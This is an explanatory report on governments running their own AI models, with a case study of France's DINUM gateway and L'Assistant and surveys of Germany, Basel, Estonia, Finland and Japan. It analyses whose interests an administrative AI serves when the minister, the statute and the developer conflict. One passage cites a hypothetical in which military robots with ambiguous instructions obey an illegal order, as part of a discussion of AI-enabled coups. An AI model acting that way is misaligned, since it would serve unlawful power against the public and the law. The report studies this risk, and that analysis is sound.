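# Government-run open-weight AI models and the control of administrative AI's loyalties

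## What does it mean for a government to run its own AI model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Governments have begun to use these models for administrative tasks such as summarizing case files, drafting letters, translating, and searching guidance. The leading models often come from foreign companies, and the simplest way to use a model is to send each request to its developer over the internet. Some governments instead run a model on machines they control. A foreign company may have published the model for anyone to download, a domestic company may license it to the state, or a public institute may have trained it. Governments do this partly in the hope of freeing administrative work from a foreign company's values and from its power to change or cut off the service.

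How justified that hope is depends on parts of the system that the official using it never sees. A single request passes through nearly all of them.

### One request, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits agency has a sixty-page appeal from a man whose disability payment the agency stopped. She gives the file to an AI assistant on her work computer and asks it to summarize his grounds and the evidence for each.

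The window she types in is the application. It passes her request to a gateway, software that receives requests from many government applications and routes each one to a model. A gateway might send anything with medical details to a model inside the government's own network, and a draft press release to a commercial one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments by researchers who include builders of two public models, stresses that national models usually work alongside commercial ones and that no single model serves every purpose. A government that runs its own model may therefore use it for only some requests.

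Before the caseworker's words reach any model, the application puts a system prompt in front of them. This is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which the user usually cannot see. Here, it might require neutral language and forbid any recommendation on the outcome. Models generally give the system prompt priority over the user's text, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, so an instruction the caseworker cannot see may override one she typed.

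Many applications also search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the request, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Here the passages would come from the agency's guidance and perhaps from tribunal rulings. An office that leaves an inconvenient ruling out of the store can change the summary without altering the model.

The model then processes all this text using its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The weights are stored as a file. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive, although running the model at a useful speed takes specialised chips. Whoever has a copy can run the model and alter it. Answering a request does not change the weights, so the man's medical history leaves no trace in them unless someone later trains the model on it.

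Logs usually record the request, the retrieved passages and the reply. An auditor can use them to work out why a summary left something out, but a manager can also use them to see which caseworkers asked what, so Lu and colleagues treat permission to view prompts and logs as a separate security question.

Before any of this, an agency may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The agency might collect several thousand appeals with summaries by its best caseworkers. A training program then adjusts the weights a little at a time to make similar replies more probable. A variant that takes less computing leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers that work alongside them. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch. In figures collected by Lu and colleagues, one public project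 used about 76,000 hours of chip time to adapt an open model of 70 billion weights, and that was a heavy adaptation that added new languages. Another project needed about 6 million hours to train a model of the same size from scratch.

The internal stack is everything between the civil servant and the model's weights that government staff or contractors administer: hosting, the gateway, system prompts, document sources, fine-tuning and logs.

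### Loyalty as behaviour under conflict

Nearly every part of that stack can bias the summary, and so can the developer's original training of the model. Suppose the appeal rests on a psychiatrist's letter describing the man's self-harm. The minister has promised fewer successful appeals and would like summaries to open with inconsistencies in the claimant's story. The statute requires the agency to weigh all relevant evidence. The developer, following its policy for the general public, trained the model to avoid detail about self-harm and to suggest a helpline.

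A summary that leads with a muddled date and omits the letter serves the minister's wish, while one that sets out the letter in full serves the statute. A summary that replaces the letter with a vague phrase and a telephone number follows the developer's policy, a result nobody in the agency chose.

An AI system is loyal to the principal its behaviour favours when principals conflict. A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests the system serves. In the example, the principals are the minister, the legislature that passed the statute, and the developer. Loyalty in this sense implies nothing about feelings. A single reply is not enough to establish it. On most files the same summary would satisfy all three principals, so it is no evidence of loyalty to any of them. A bad summary is also weak evidence, since a poor model may miss the letter just because it is on page 52.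 A tester would have to run many files in which only the conflict varies.

Earlier writers defined an AI system's loyalty as loyalty to its user. Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden (2020), in *AI loyalty*, called a system loyal to the degree that it minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user's interests first. They had consumers in mind. The law of agency offers a model, since an agent such as a lawyer or broker owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes as a duty to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. A shopping assistant secretly instructed to prefer certain sellers plainly breaches that duty. The definition fits a benefits agency badly. The caseworker is the user, but she is herself an agent of the department and ultimately of the law, and she may personally be best served by a summary short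 enough to let her finish the file quickly. The claimant has the most at stake but is neither the user nor the employer.

Leaving the conflict unsettled does not make a system neutral. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical case in which makers of military robots train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots obey an illegal order. The scenario assumes far stronger AI than existed at the time of the report, but ordinary instructions can have the same gap. A system prompt that tells an assistant to "follow ministerial priorities and applicable law" also does not specify which comes first.

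### Why states worry about the loyalty of officials

Governments had this problem with human officials long before AI. No minister can read every appeal, so officials act on the minister's behalf, and an official who knows far more than the minister is hard to supervise. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) extends this point to AI agents, which become difficult to monitor or override when their expertise far exceeds that of their principals.

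Students of administration usually describe the loyalty a state wants from its officials with two ideals. Neutral competence means doing expert work, within the law, in the same way for whichever party governs. Political responsiveness means actively carrying out the programme voters chose, including the parts officials dislike. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant leans towards obedience, executing an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions", as quoted in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025). The paper also describes bureaucracy as a steward that keeps conditions stable over the long run for the public and the government itself, and it acknowledges that this job can conflict with carrying out legislation.

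Officials exercise independent judgment most clearly when an order is improper. According to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), a blog post on presidential power, the heads of the US Treasury and the tax service declined to use President Nixon's "enemies list" as a basis for audits, even though he could have dismissed either of them. They believed they had an independent duty to the law, and the tax service's strong tradition of independence supported them.

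O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list several things that help American officials refuse to break the law: legal protection for those who refuse, the risk of prosecution under a later president, and the officials' own political and moral commitments. An AI system has none of these by default. The three legal scholars expect executive agencies to get systems optimised for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. They also concede that bureaucratic friction obstructs lawful programmes as well as unlawful ones, and that reasonable people disagree about how much of it a democracy should want.

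An administrative AI could also be built to follow the objectives of a statute rather than the orders of a superior. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers such systems and suggests that reliable ones would reduce the need for procedural safeguards. The argument depends heavily on that reliability. If it could be achieved, the caseworker's assistant might follow the benefits statute more closely than some ministers would like, and more closely than a tired official with a target to meet.

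### Four ways to obtain a model

Who chooses among these dispositions depends partly on how the government obtained its model. Lu and colleagues order the options by how much control they provide and how much money and skill they require. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

The least demanding option is to rent a model through a vendor's service. The government sends each request to the vendor's machines, pays by the volume of text, and needs almost no hardware of its own. The vendor keeps the weights and may alter the model's performance, raise the price or suspend the service without warning. A foreign vendor is also subject to its own country's laws. The policy institute Chatham House points to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, including data stored abroad.

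A government can instead put proprietary weights on a national cloud. The vendor does not publish these weights, and a customer may use them only on the vendor's terms, even on a cloud of the customer's choosing. The model version no longer changes unexpectedly, and the data can stay inside an approved perimeter. However, vendors use the word "national" loosely. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that some sovereign clouds have a local operator, while in others the American company still owns and runs everything and adds software controls on top. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. This protects stored files well, but a machine ordinarily has to decrypt an appeal to summarise it, and the protection then depends on the hardware and on whoever operates it. Microsoft and Amazon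 also promise to contest foreign orders in court, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an admission that American jurisdiction still reaches these clouds.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download under a licence, usually without its training data. A government self-hosts such a model by running it on machines that the government owns or controls, so requests do not pass through the developer. The licence still binds the government, but a developer that objects to some use has to go to court because it cannot shut the model off.

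A domestically trained model is one whose main training run was done by or for a national institution. This is the most expensive arrangement and the only one in which the state's side chooses the training data. The institution may be a laboratory, a university or a state-owned company, so the people who can retrain the model are not necessarily in the department that uses it. A foreign model adapted at home belongs in the open-weights category, even if the government announces it as a "national" model. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by a co-author of an index of such projects, counts 40 government-backed model projects that had disclosed their method by January 2026: 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both.

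| Arrangement | Who can read requests | Who can withdraw the model | Who can change its weights | Who can change its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rented through a vendor's service | The vendor, within its contract and its home country's law; government administrators | The vendor | The vendor | The government, beneath any instructions or filters of the vendor's own |
| Proprietary weights on a national cloud | Government administrators; the cloud operator, as far as encryption and contract allow | The vendor, by ending the licence; the cloud operator, by ending the hosting | The vendor; the government where the licence permits fine-tuning | The government, within the licence |
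| Self-hosted open weights | Government administrators and their contractors | The government; the developer cannot recall a copy | The government and its contractors | The government and its contractors |
| Domestically trained model, hosted by the state | Government administrators and their contractors | The government; the training institution, if it keeps the only copy | The training institution; the government if it holds a copy | The government and its contractors |

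The table describes a single point in time. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that a state can seek control over training, over the running of the model, or over both, and that later updates and links to outside services can gradually bring back foreign dependence. A department that self-hosts this year's open model can keep it for as long as it likes, but it can get a newer one next year only if somebody publishes it.

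### Two claims about what ownership does

Towards the bottom of the table, "the government" replaces the vendor in most cells. One explanation is that owning the weights removes outside influence. Grogan (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writing that a government that holds the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". He was writing in March 2026, just after the US government had designated the developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) records that the company won a preliminary injunction in that dispute later that month. Grogan's argument is about supply. The vendor cannot withdraw a model that its policy no longer governs, and its finances and staff no longer matter. This does not settle whether the model still carries the developer's values. Lu and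 colleagues come closer to claiming that ownership removes those values, since they hold that owning a model lets an institution keep the model's embedded values in line with national norms. They add that the makers of most "open-source" models do not fully disclose the original training.

The rival account is that ownership only moves control from a foreign company to whoever administers the internal system. Its main premise comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, who observe that data centres and model weights are easier to bring under central control than a human workforce. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* warns that models developed under government oversight may also incorporate the state's own censorship. It finds this danger greatest in authoritarian countries but does not exempt democracies. Neither source shows that owning the weights causes the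 harm. An obedient rented model would also serve an overbearing minister unless the vendor's terms forbade the use and the vendor was willing to enforce them, so the argument depends on the further premise that vendors sometimes act as a check.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the debate over AI sovereignty, finds that writers use the term to ask who may control a system, what that control covers, and whose purposes the system serves. Possessing the weights settles much of the first question, but the rest is disputed. The claim that ownership removes outside influence would be doubtful if the helpline number kept appearing in the caseworker's summaries after the government had taken over the whole stack. The claim that ownership only moves control would be doubtful if no single office could rewrite her system prompt or retrain the model without another's consent. Both claims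 could also be partly right about the same ministry, if the vendor were gone but a political adviser edited the prompt.

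## What did France build, and what does its main assistant run on?

The French state's digital directorate, DINUM, first fine-tuned open-weight models for public servants. It then built its main assistant on models from Mistral AI, a French company, under an agreement that describes those models as proprietary. The government has called both tools sovereign.

DINUM, a service of the prime minister, has 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million. Its director, Stéphanie Schaer, gave those figures under oath in April 2026 at a hearing on digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report from the government inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA, puts DINUM's AI commitments between 2023 and 2025 at €8.7 million. Sums of that size make it nearly impossible to train a large model from scratch. The chip time that Lu and colleagues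 recorded for one such model would cost €12 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour, excluding staff costs.

### Albert, first a model and then a gateway

DINUM therefore started from weights that others had trained. French administrations publish models on the sharing site Hugging Face through an account called AgentPublic, which lists two conversational models under the name Albert. DINUM made one, Albert Light, from Llama 2, an open-weight model by the American company Meta. It made the other, Guillaume Tell, from OpenHermes 2.5, which outside developers had already fine-tuned from a small Mistral model, so DINUM was at least the third party to train those weights. Later files on the account have Llama 3 in their names, which suggests that DINUM moved to Meta's next model. The tax directorate also used Llama 2 for a tool that summarises parliamentary amendments.

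In the press release *Intelligence artificielle*, the French government called Albert "sovereign, free and open" and promised personalised answers with visible sources. The first users were to be volunteer advisers at France Services, a network of local offices where people get help with state paperwork.

That trial ran in 48 offices and failed, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026), but AFP gave no reason. DINUM describes the period more positively. Its activity report lists "Albert MFS", apparently the France Services version, among eight AI products that its incubator developed with partner administrations for €1.2 million. Models of 7 to 13 billion weights are small, so weak answers would be a plausible reason to stop. But an assistant that retrieves outdated guidance also gives bad answers, whatever model it uses, and advisers with people waiting may not have had time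 to check a chatbot's work. Without a published evaluation, the failure is poor evidence against open-weight models as such. The government plans another trial in some France Services offices from autumn 2026, with a new tool for telephone advisers.

The name Albert survived on a different product, a gateway called Albert API. A government reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, presents it as a way for administrations to share technical resources. DINUM's *Albert API* describes the service as the directorate's own installation of OpenGateLLM, gateway software that the French state wrote and published as open source. The gateway serves both open-weight and proprietary models, and it can also search documents, read scanned pages and sort texts. It accepts requests in the format that OpenAI popularised, so a programmer can connect an existing application with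 few changes. Using this format sends nothing to OpenAI.

DINUM says that more than 70 public projects use the gateway and that it handles over 100,000 requests a week. That averages about 1,400 per project, which is a modest load for a national service and consistent with many of the projects being small or experimental. The machines belong to Outscale, a French cloud company owned by the software group Dassault Systèmes. DINUM says it will soon also use Nubo, a government cloud run by the public finance directorate.

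### Whose models does the gateway serve?

DINUM's *Modèles disponibles* lists the thirteen models the gateway offered in October 2026, with their licences and retirement dates. None of the fine-tuned Albert models is among them.

| Developer | Country | Models | Use | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Ministral 3 8B; Mistral Small 3.2 | Chat and image analysis | Apache 2.0 |
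| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (partner ministries only) | Chat, reasoning, code and images | Modified MIT |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral OCR (partner ministries only) | Reading scanned documents | Proprietary |
| LightOn | France | LightOnOCR-2 | Reading scanned documents | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b; Whisper large v3 | Complex general tasks; transcribing speech | Apache 2.0 |
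| Google | United States | Gemma 4 31B (on trial) | Chat and image analysis | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash (on trial) | Code | MIT |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Coder 30B; Qwen3-VL Embedding (on trial) | Code; searching text and images | Apache 2.0 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | China | bge-m3; bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Searching documents | MIT |

Five of the thirteen models are French, five are Chinese and three are American. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let the state run and alter the models, so for nearly all of them DINUM has the control over weights that the third arrangement offers. But other people, most of them outside Europe, decided how the models were trained.

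DINUM warns that DeepSeek's model may censor some answers, recommends it only for writing code, and is using the trial period to find out whether this risk rules out permanent use. DINUM hosts the model itself, so no request reaches DeepSeek. It gives no such warning about the Chinese models that handle document search. These convert passages into numbers and rank them by relevance, which helps determine what text a chat model receives. Nothing in DINUM's notes suggests that the rankings are poor or biased, but a bias there would be harder to notice than a chat model's refusal to answer.

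The list also changes quickly. DINUM has scheduled Mistral Small for removal on 1 December 2026 and names Google's Gemma as its replacement. A DeepSeek model is due to replace Alibaba's coding model at the end of October. Applications can request a model by a general label, such as "openweight-medium", instead of by name. DINUM proposes to move that label from Mistral Small to Gemma, which would switch any application using it from a French model to an American one without any change to the application's code.

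### L'Assistant and its agreement with Mistral

L'Assistant is the product most state employees will see, a general chat window where they can paste text or upload files. Its legal record begins with the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, an agreement of 13 November 2025 between that ministry and DINUM. The agreement implements a partnership in which DINUM would test Mistral's proprietary models ("modèles propriétaires") in several state products until June 2026. DINUM agreed to supply a chat assistant before the end of 2025, running on "the commercial model Mistral Medium V3 or higher". The ministry agreed to contribute at most €129,849.19.

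The agreement mostly concerns accounting between two parts of the state. It does not include the terms between DINUM and Mistral, which would determine whether DINUM may fine-tune the weights or keep a copy after the contract ends. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the eventual aim of offering the company's own chatbot, le Chat, to all 5.7 million public servants in France. DINUM instead deployed its own interface, which runs on Mistral's models.

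The models run on dedicated Outscale machines certified under SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to cloud services. DINUM relies on it to shield sensitive data from foreign law. According to another hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the state must use a certified service only when the data are covered by a secret protected by law and a breach is also liable to harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property. The disability appeal in the earlier example would probably meet both conditions because it contains medical records, but a draft press release would not. Schaer told the inquiry that a guide published in February 2026 counts office software among the systems concerned, because most officials may come across sensitive data in it. The same reasoning applies to a general chat assistant.

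SecNumCloud certification answers the objection that Meinhardt and colleagues raised about American "sovereign" clouds, whose operators remain subject to American courts. It applies to the hosting service, and a certified cloud can run a model with any political leaning and any licence. An official can therefore use the certification to judge who can access her files, but not how the model will summarise them.

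### What the pilot measured

DINUM issued 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. Over the first six months, users sent more than half a million messages to DINUM's *L'Assistant* and uploaded 150,000 documents. That is about 50 messages per user, or two a week.

DITP, the directorate for reform of public services, evaluated the pilot with DINUM, the economic and justice ministries, and researchers from three laboratories. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) combines questionnaires, 19 interviews and three focus groups with 33 participants. In the economic ministries, 1,359 testers answered the opening questionnaire, 874 the March one and 465 the June one; 700 justice ministry staff answered in January. DITP does not state how many people received each questionnaire, so response rates cannot be calculated. But the number of replies from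 the economic ministries fell steeply, and if the testers who lost interest also stopped replying, the satisfaction figures are too high. DITP warns that the sample does not resemble the civil service, since 86% of respondents belonged to the top grade and only a fifth were beginners with generative AI.

Among those who answered, 75% found L'Assistant useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Two thirds believed it saved them time, although one manager said it saved him none because he had to check everything. Lack of trust in the answers was the most common obstacle to use, and 76% of respondents to the final questionnaire named errors as a risk. The government also wanted staff to stop using unapproved tools, and 56% said they now used services such as ChatGPT less often at work. However, 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better.

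DITP also ran a small experiment in the focus groups. One group wrote an email reply without the assistant and then summarised a six-page document with it. The other used the assistant for the email but not for the summary. Two independent markers graded the results out of 20 against criteria fixed beforehand.

| Task | Time without | Time with | Mark without | Mark with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
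| Summary | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The direction of the effect is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain. Each person did a given task only once, so every row compares different people, with about sixteen in each group, and a few quick writers could produce a two-minute gap. DITP says the results must not be generalised to all public servants.

The more serious limitation for choosing a model is that the experiment compared L'Assistant only with working without AI. It did not include gpt-oss or any other model already on DINUM's gateway, so it gives no reason to prefer Mistral to an open-weight alternative. No one tested for the conflicts of loyalty that matter here either, such as whether a summary plays down evidence that is awkward for a minister. DITP does list "strategic dependence" among thirteen deferred costs that AI adoption may bring.

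### A million users, and a model that may have changed its status

On 16 June 2026 the minister for public action and accounts, David Amiel, opened L'Assistant to about one million of the 2.6 million people who work for the central state. He called it "perfectly secure and perfectly sovereign". His office put the cost at about €700,000, including access to Mistral's models, but AFP did not report what period that covers. Under the November agreement, the pilot was meant to guide purchasing from mid-2026. DITP was still collecting its last questionnaire in June, so the government can hardly have waited for a full analysis.

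The launch was part of "Notre IA" ("our AI"), a plan with €655 million in additional funding. Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l'État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists the main items: one common assistant to replace several chatbots that administrations had built separately, a platform of public data for AI, wider access to the armed forces ministry's own AI portal, and a French replacement for the American firm Palantir's software at the domestic intelligence service. In January 2027, ARIANE, a new national authority for AI and the state's digital systems, will take over from DINUM. In the foreword to a guide for public servants published by DINUM (2026), Amiel urges the state to choose the AI it wants rather than put up with what it is given. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reports that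 the state forbids its staff to use tools like ChatGPT and imposes a French model.

It is less clear which French model L'Assistant runs on, but it is probably Mistral Medium 3.5. AFP says only that Mistral's models power L'Assistant, and DINUM names no version in its description of the product. The best clue is that the gateway still accepts the older identifier "mistral-medium-2508" as another name for Medium 3.5, so an application written for the earlier model now receives the newer one. Medium 3.5 also meets the agreement's requirement of "V3 or higher". However, L'Assistant's machines are dedicated to the partnership and could run a different model.

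If it does, the model has changed category since the agreement. DINUM links the entry to a Hugging Face page for Medium 3.5 and gives its licence as "Modified MIT", so Mistral has apparently published the weights. That makes Medium 3.5 an open-weight model by the definition used here. The state would have moved from the second arrangement to something close to the third because its supplier decided to publish. The state has no assurance that the next version will be open too, and Mistral OCR, on the same list, is still proprietary.

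Through the gateway, Medium 3.5, France's flagship model, is still available only to partner ministries that ask for it. DINUM suggests gpt-oss-120b, from the American company OpenAI, to everybody else. Cost may explain the restriction, since Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion of its weights for each piece of text, while gpt-oss, a model of similar size, uses only about 5 billion. The restriction could equally be left over from the original contract.

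### Why Mistral?

Officials have explained parts of this choice. Schaer told the inquiry that DINUM contracts with Outscale and Mistral because the state needs computing capacity that keeps data secure in order to use AI. She also argued that ministries save money by sharing chips and expertise, since they do not all need them at the same time. Amiel said that French citizens' data should not pass through servers the state does not control. Schaer described a general strategy of combining open-source software with partnerships with trusted industrial firms, and using public purchasing to strengthen French and European suppliers.

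Most of these reasons support the choice of Outscale, but they support the choice of Mistral much less. An American or Chinese open-weight model on the same machines would keep the data just as secure, as DINUM's gateway regularly shows. The case for Mistral in particular has to rest on industrial policy, which Schaer openly cited in general terms, or on quality, for which DINUM has published no comparative test. The following reasons are inferences. Mistral's Medium models may well have beaten the open-weight models that DINUM could run in late 2025. The company could also offer support that doesn't come with a downloaded model. And a minister who wants to announce a French assistant needs a French model.

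The official definition of sovereignty makes the choice easier to justify. A February 2026 circular from the prime minister defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to act autonomously by controlling dependence on "non-European actors" in infrastructure, software, services, hosting and hardware. Mistral is European, so dependence on it falls outside this definition. The definition does not require open weights or cover the values a model acquires in training. Schaer told the inquiry that in practice DINUM tests for immunity from foreign law and the ability to replace any component. A proprietary French model on a French cloud can pass both tests.

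### The power strip

Amiel calls the second test the doctrine of the "multiprise", the French word for a power strip. He defines it as refusing technological lock-in and "dependence on a single model or supplier". DINUM can replace the model, like an appliance plugged into the strip, and keep the chat window, the user accounts and the gateway.

The design protects the state against a supplier that raises prices, goes bankrupt or withdraws. Reporters asked Amiel's office what would happen if a foreign company bought Mistral, and it answered that the use of Mistral's technology in L'Assistant is "reversible". AFP reported no further detail, and what the answer means in practice depends on which model L'Assistant runs on. If the weights are proprietary, a hostile new owner could end the licence when the contract allowed, and the state would have to switch to another model. If L'Assistant runs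 on Medium 3.5 and DINUM has kept a copy of the published weights, the state would lose only future versions. The risk of losing access was topical because, according to Alliancy, the American government had restricted access to two models from Anthropic, an American developer, the weekend before the launch.

Being able to switch models does less to address how each model was trained. Replacing Mistral Medium with gpt-oss would exchange the training choices of a company in Paris for those of a company in San Francisco, and L'Assistant's million users might notice only a change in tone. DINUM would also need to test the new model on the administration's own tasks and rewrite the system prompts it had tuned to the old one. The system that makes switching possible also has a single operator, which will be ARIANE from January 2027.

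## Which other governments run their own models, and whose models are they?

France put its main assistant on a French model because a French company sells one. Not every government has that choice. Germany and the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt run foreign open-weight models on machines they control. Japan offers its officials proprietary American models on a government cloud while it tests Japanese alternatives. Portugal, Switzerland and Singapore have backed models of their own, but there is much less evidence that any ministry uses those models than that they exist.

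### Open weights on government machines

The nearest German counterpart to DINUM's gateway is KIPITZ, a system that gives federal staff access to language models. heise online's *Invisible Revolution* reports that the administration developed the software itself and that it is closed-source, while the models behind it are open. KIPITZ is meant to keep sensitive data off the servers of American technology companies. The 2026 budget sets aside €1.7 million for it, but heise online puts the cost of the hardware at an estimated €40 million, more than four times what DINUM committed to AI in three years. DINUM avoids buying its own hardware by running its models on Outscale's machines.

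German federal bodies mostly run non-European open models on the administration's internal infrastructure, according to heise online's report on *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study by Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) for the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The report lists Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma among the main such models on the market. The finding covers federal bodies as a group, so the mix inside KIPITZ may differ. If it does hold for KIPITZ, the system runs American models on German servers, which still protects German files from disclosure by keeping them off American servers. The Fraunhofer researchers recommend that authorities use interchangeable open-source solutions for digital sovereignty, which is close to the French idea of the power strip.

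German states and cities have similar systems. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (2025), from the same Fraunhofer centre, ÖFIT, compared seven that serve federal, state or municipal offices and found that they had largely similar uses and many technical features in common. German administrations have in effect built much the same stack several times, and ÖFIT expects them to benefit from reusing one another's work.

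The federal digital ministry has ordered a shared platform for all three levels of government. T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) announces that the company's parent, Deutsche Telekom, won the contract together with SAP as the top-ranked bidder, after Google and the German firm adesso withdrew their complaints about the tender. iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI* instead describes a group in which the IT company SVA designs the architecture and Schwarz Digits supplies its Stackit cloud, with KIPITZ among the first applications. The accounts name different companies, possibly because the ministry chose more than one bidder. Such a platform provides machines and software for running applications, but the administration still has to decide whose models to run on it. It could choose a European supplier. Lu and colleagues report that France and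 Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and SAP in November 2025 for public administration, hosted in European data centres and overseen by a board of European nationals.

Basel-Stadt works on a much smaller scale but is more open about its models. DCC-BS's *Hosted Models & AI APIs* lists the models that the canton's data competence centre hosts. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, serves four applications: a text tool, a translator, a report generator and a bot that answers from stored documents. Alibaba's Qwen 3 is listed with the same four applications, but the canton has deactivated it and will retire it in favour of Gemma. It has also retired Llama 3.3. It switched off a newer Qwen model for technical rather than political reasons, because the model generated too much text while reasoning.

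The file name shows that Basel uses a copy of Gemma that the American software company Red Hat published in a compressed format, with about four bits per weight instead of the usual sixteen. Compression lets the model run on cheaper hardware. It also means that a third organisation altered the weights after Google released them and before the canton used them, as happened with DINUM's Guillaume Tell.

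Estonia has treated Chinese AI more severely, but its decision concerns online services, to which users send their text. ERR News' *Estonia warns public to avoid DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico AI platforms* reports that Estonian state agencies may not use DeepSeek and that the justice and digital ministry gave Alibaba's Qwen chatbot a red security rating. The minister objected to data processing in China, Chinese law, limited information about security, and documented risks of censorship and influence. A government that downloads the weights and runs them itself, as Basel did with Qwen, avoids the objections about data processing and Chinese law, but the one about censorship and influence still applies. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot received green ratings in the same assessment, so foreign origin alone did not count against a service.

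Finland's system is the most recent and the hardest to classify. Helsinki Times (2026) reports that the foreign ministry began piloting an assistant called UMAI with a limited group of staff on 13 October 2026. It runs in an environment approved for material at security level IV, the lowest of Finland's classified levels. The ministry and Valtori, the government's IT centre, are piloting an AI platform that the whole central government is meant to share. The foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, linked the project to Europe's ability to "control critical technologies".

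The ministry's announcement, as Helsinki Times reports it, does not name the model. The ministry says that confidentiality requirements restrict the use of conventional AI services, so UMAI probably does not send its requests to a developer's own machines. It could instead use open weights, proprietary weights under licence, or a model trained in Finland. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who trained the model, even if they believe the ministry about where the data stay.

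### Japan rents American models while it tests its own

Japan has the largest of these systems. The country's Digital Agency built and operates Gennai, which gives civil servants a chat window and about forty applications for tasks such as translation, minutes and legal research. About 100,000 staff had access on 29 May 2026, according to the agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), and the agency planned to reach 180,000 across all ministries in a pilot that lasts until March 2027. Japan has roughly 290,000 general-service national civil servants, according to Digital Today. In late October, Jiji Press' *ＡＩ源内、複数作業を自動化＝政府、「エージェント機能」付与* described Gennai as a system that about 180,000 officials use, but neither this figure nor the agency's access figures show how many of them open it in a given week.

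In May, users of the chat window could choose among three versions of Claude, from the American developer Anthropic, and Amazon's Nova Lite. All four models have proprietary weights. They run on Japan's Government Cloud, where the data stay in Japan under direct contracts governed by Japanese law, according to slides by the Digital Agency (2025). The slides also list the models available there in October 2025: Claude through Amazon, Gemini through Google, GPT-4o through Microsoft, and Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss through Oracle. Llama and gpt-oss have open weights, so officials at the agency could have chosen an open-weight model for the chat window.

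Gennai therefore belongs to the second arrangement, in which proprietary weights run on a national cloud, and even that cloud is mostly foreign. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes SAKURA Cloud as the only domestically developed service within the Government Cloud. The agency began using SAKURA Cloud in summer 2026.

Officials already use Gennai for politically delicate work, including drafting the answers that ministers give in the Diet, Japan's parliament. One minister, Matsumoto, told reporters that his staff draft answers with Gennai and check the facts before he reviews and approves the text, according to Digital Today. The Digital Agency launched a prototype application for this purpose on 30 October, according to its *Government AI GENAI*. The application was meant to search past proceedings, propose a draft and look for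 contradictions. The agency does not say which model drafts the answers, but American models have dominated Gennai's menu, so a model trained in the United States has probably helped to write what Japanese ministers say in parliament.

Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) reports that on 20 October the agency began introducing agents in Gennai, programs that carry out a series of steps from one instruction. The article describes one tool as equivalent to Anthropic's Claude Cowork and another, planned for December, as equivalent to Claude Code. These comparisons are of functions and do not prove that Claude powers either tool. Staff will also be able to package their working methods as "skills" and share them across ministries. Jiji Press gives the example of a skill that records which members of the Diet tend to ask about data.

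Japan does not intend to depend on American models indefinitely. In May the Digital Agency signed contracts with five Japanese companies, NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, to try their models in Gennai. Three of the models, tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime, are to run on SAKURA Cloud. From September to November 2026, staff at the agency and several ministries were due to choose their preferred answers from different models, shown in random order and without the models' names. In *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), the agency promises a summary of the results in winter and paid contracts for the best models from fiscal year 2027.

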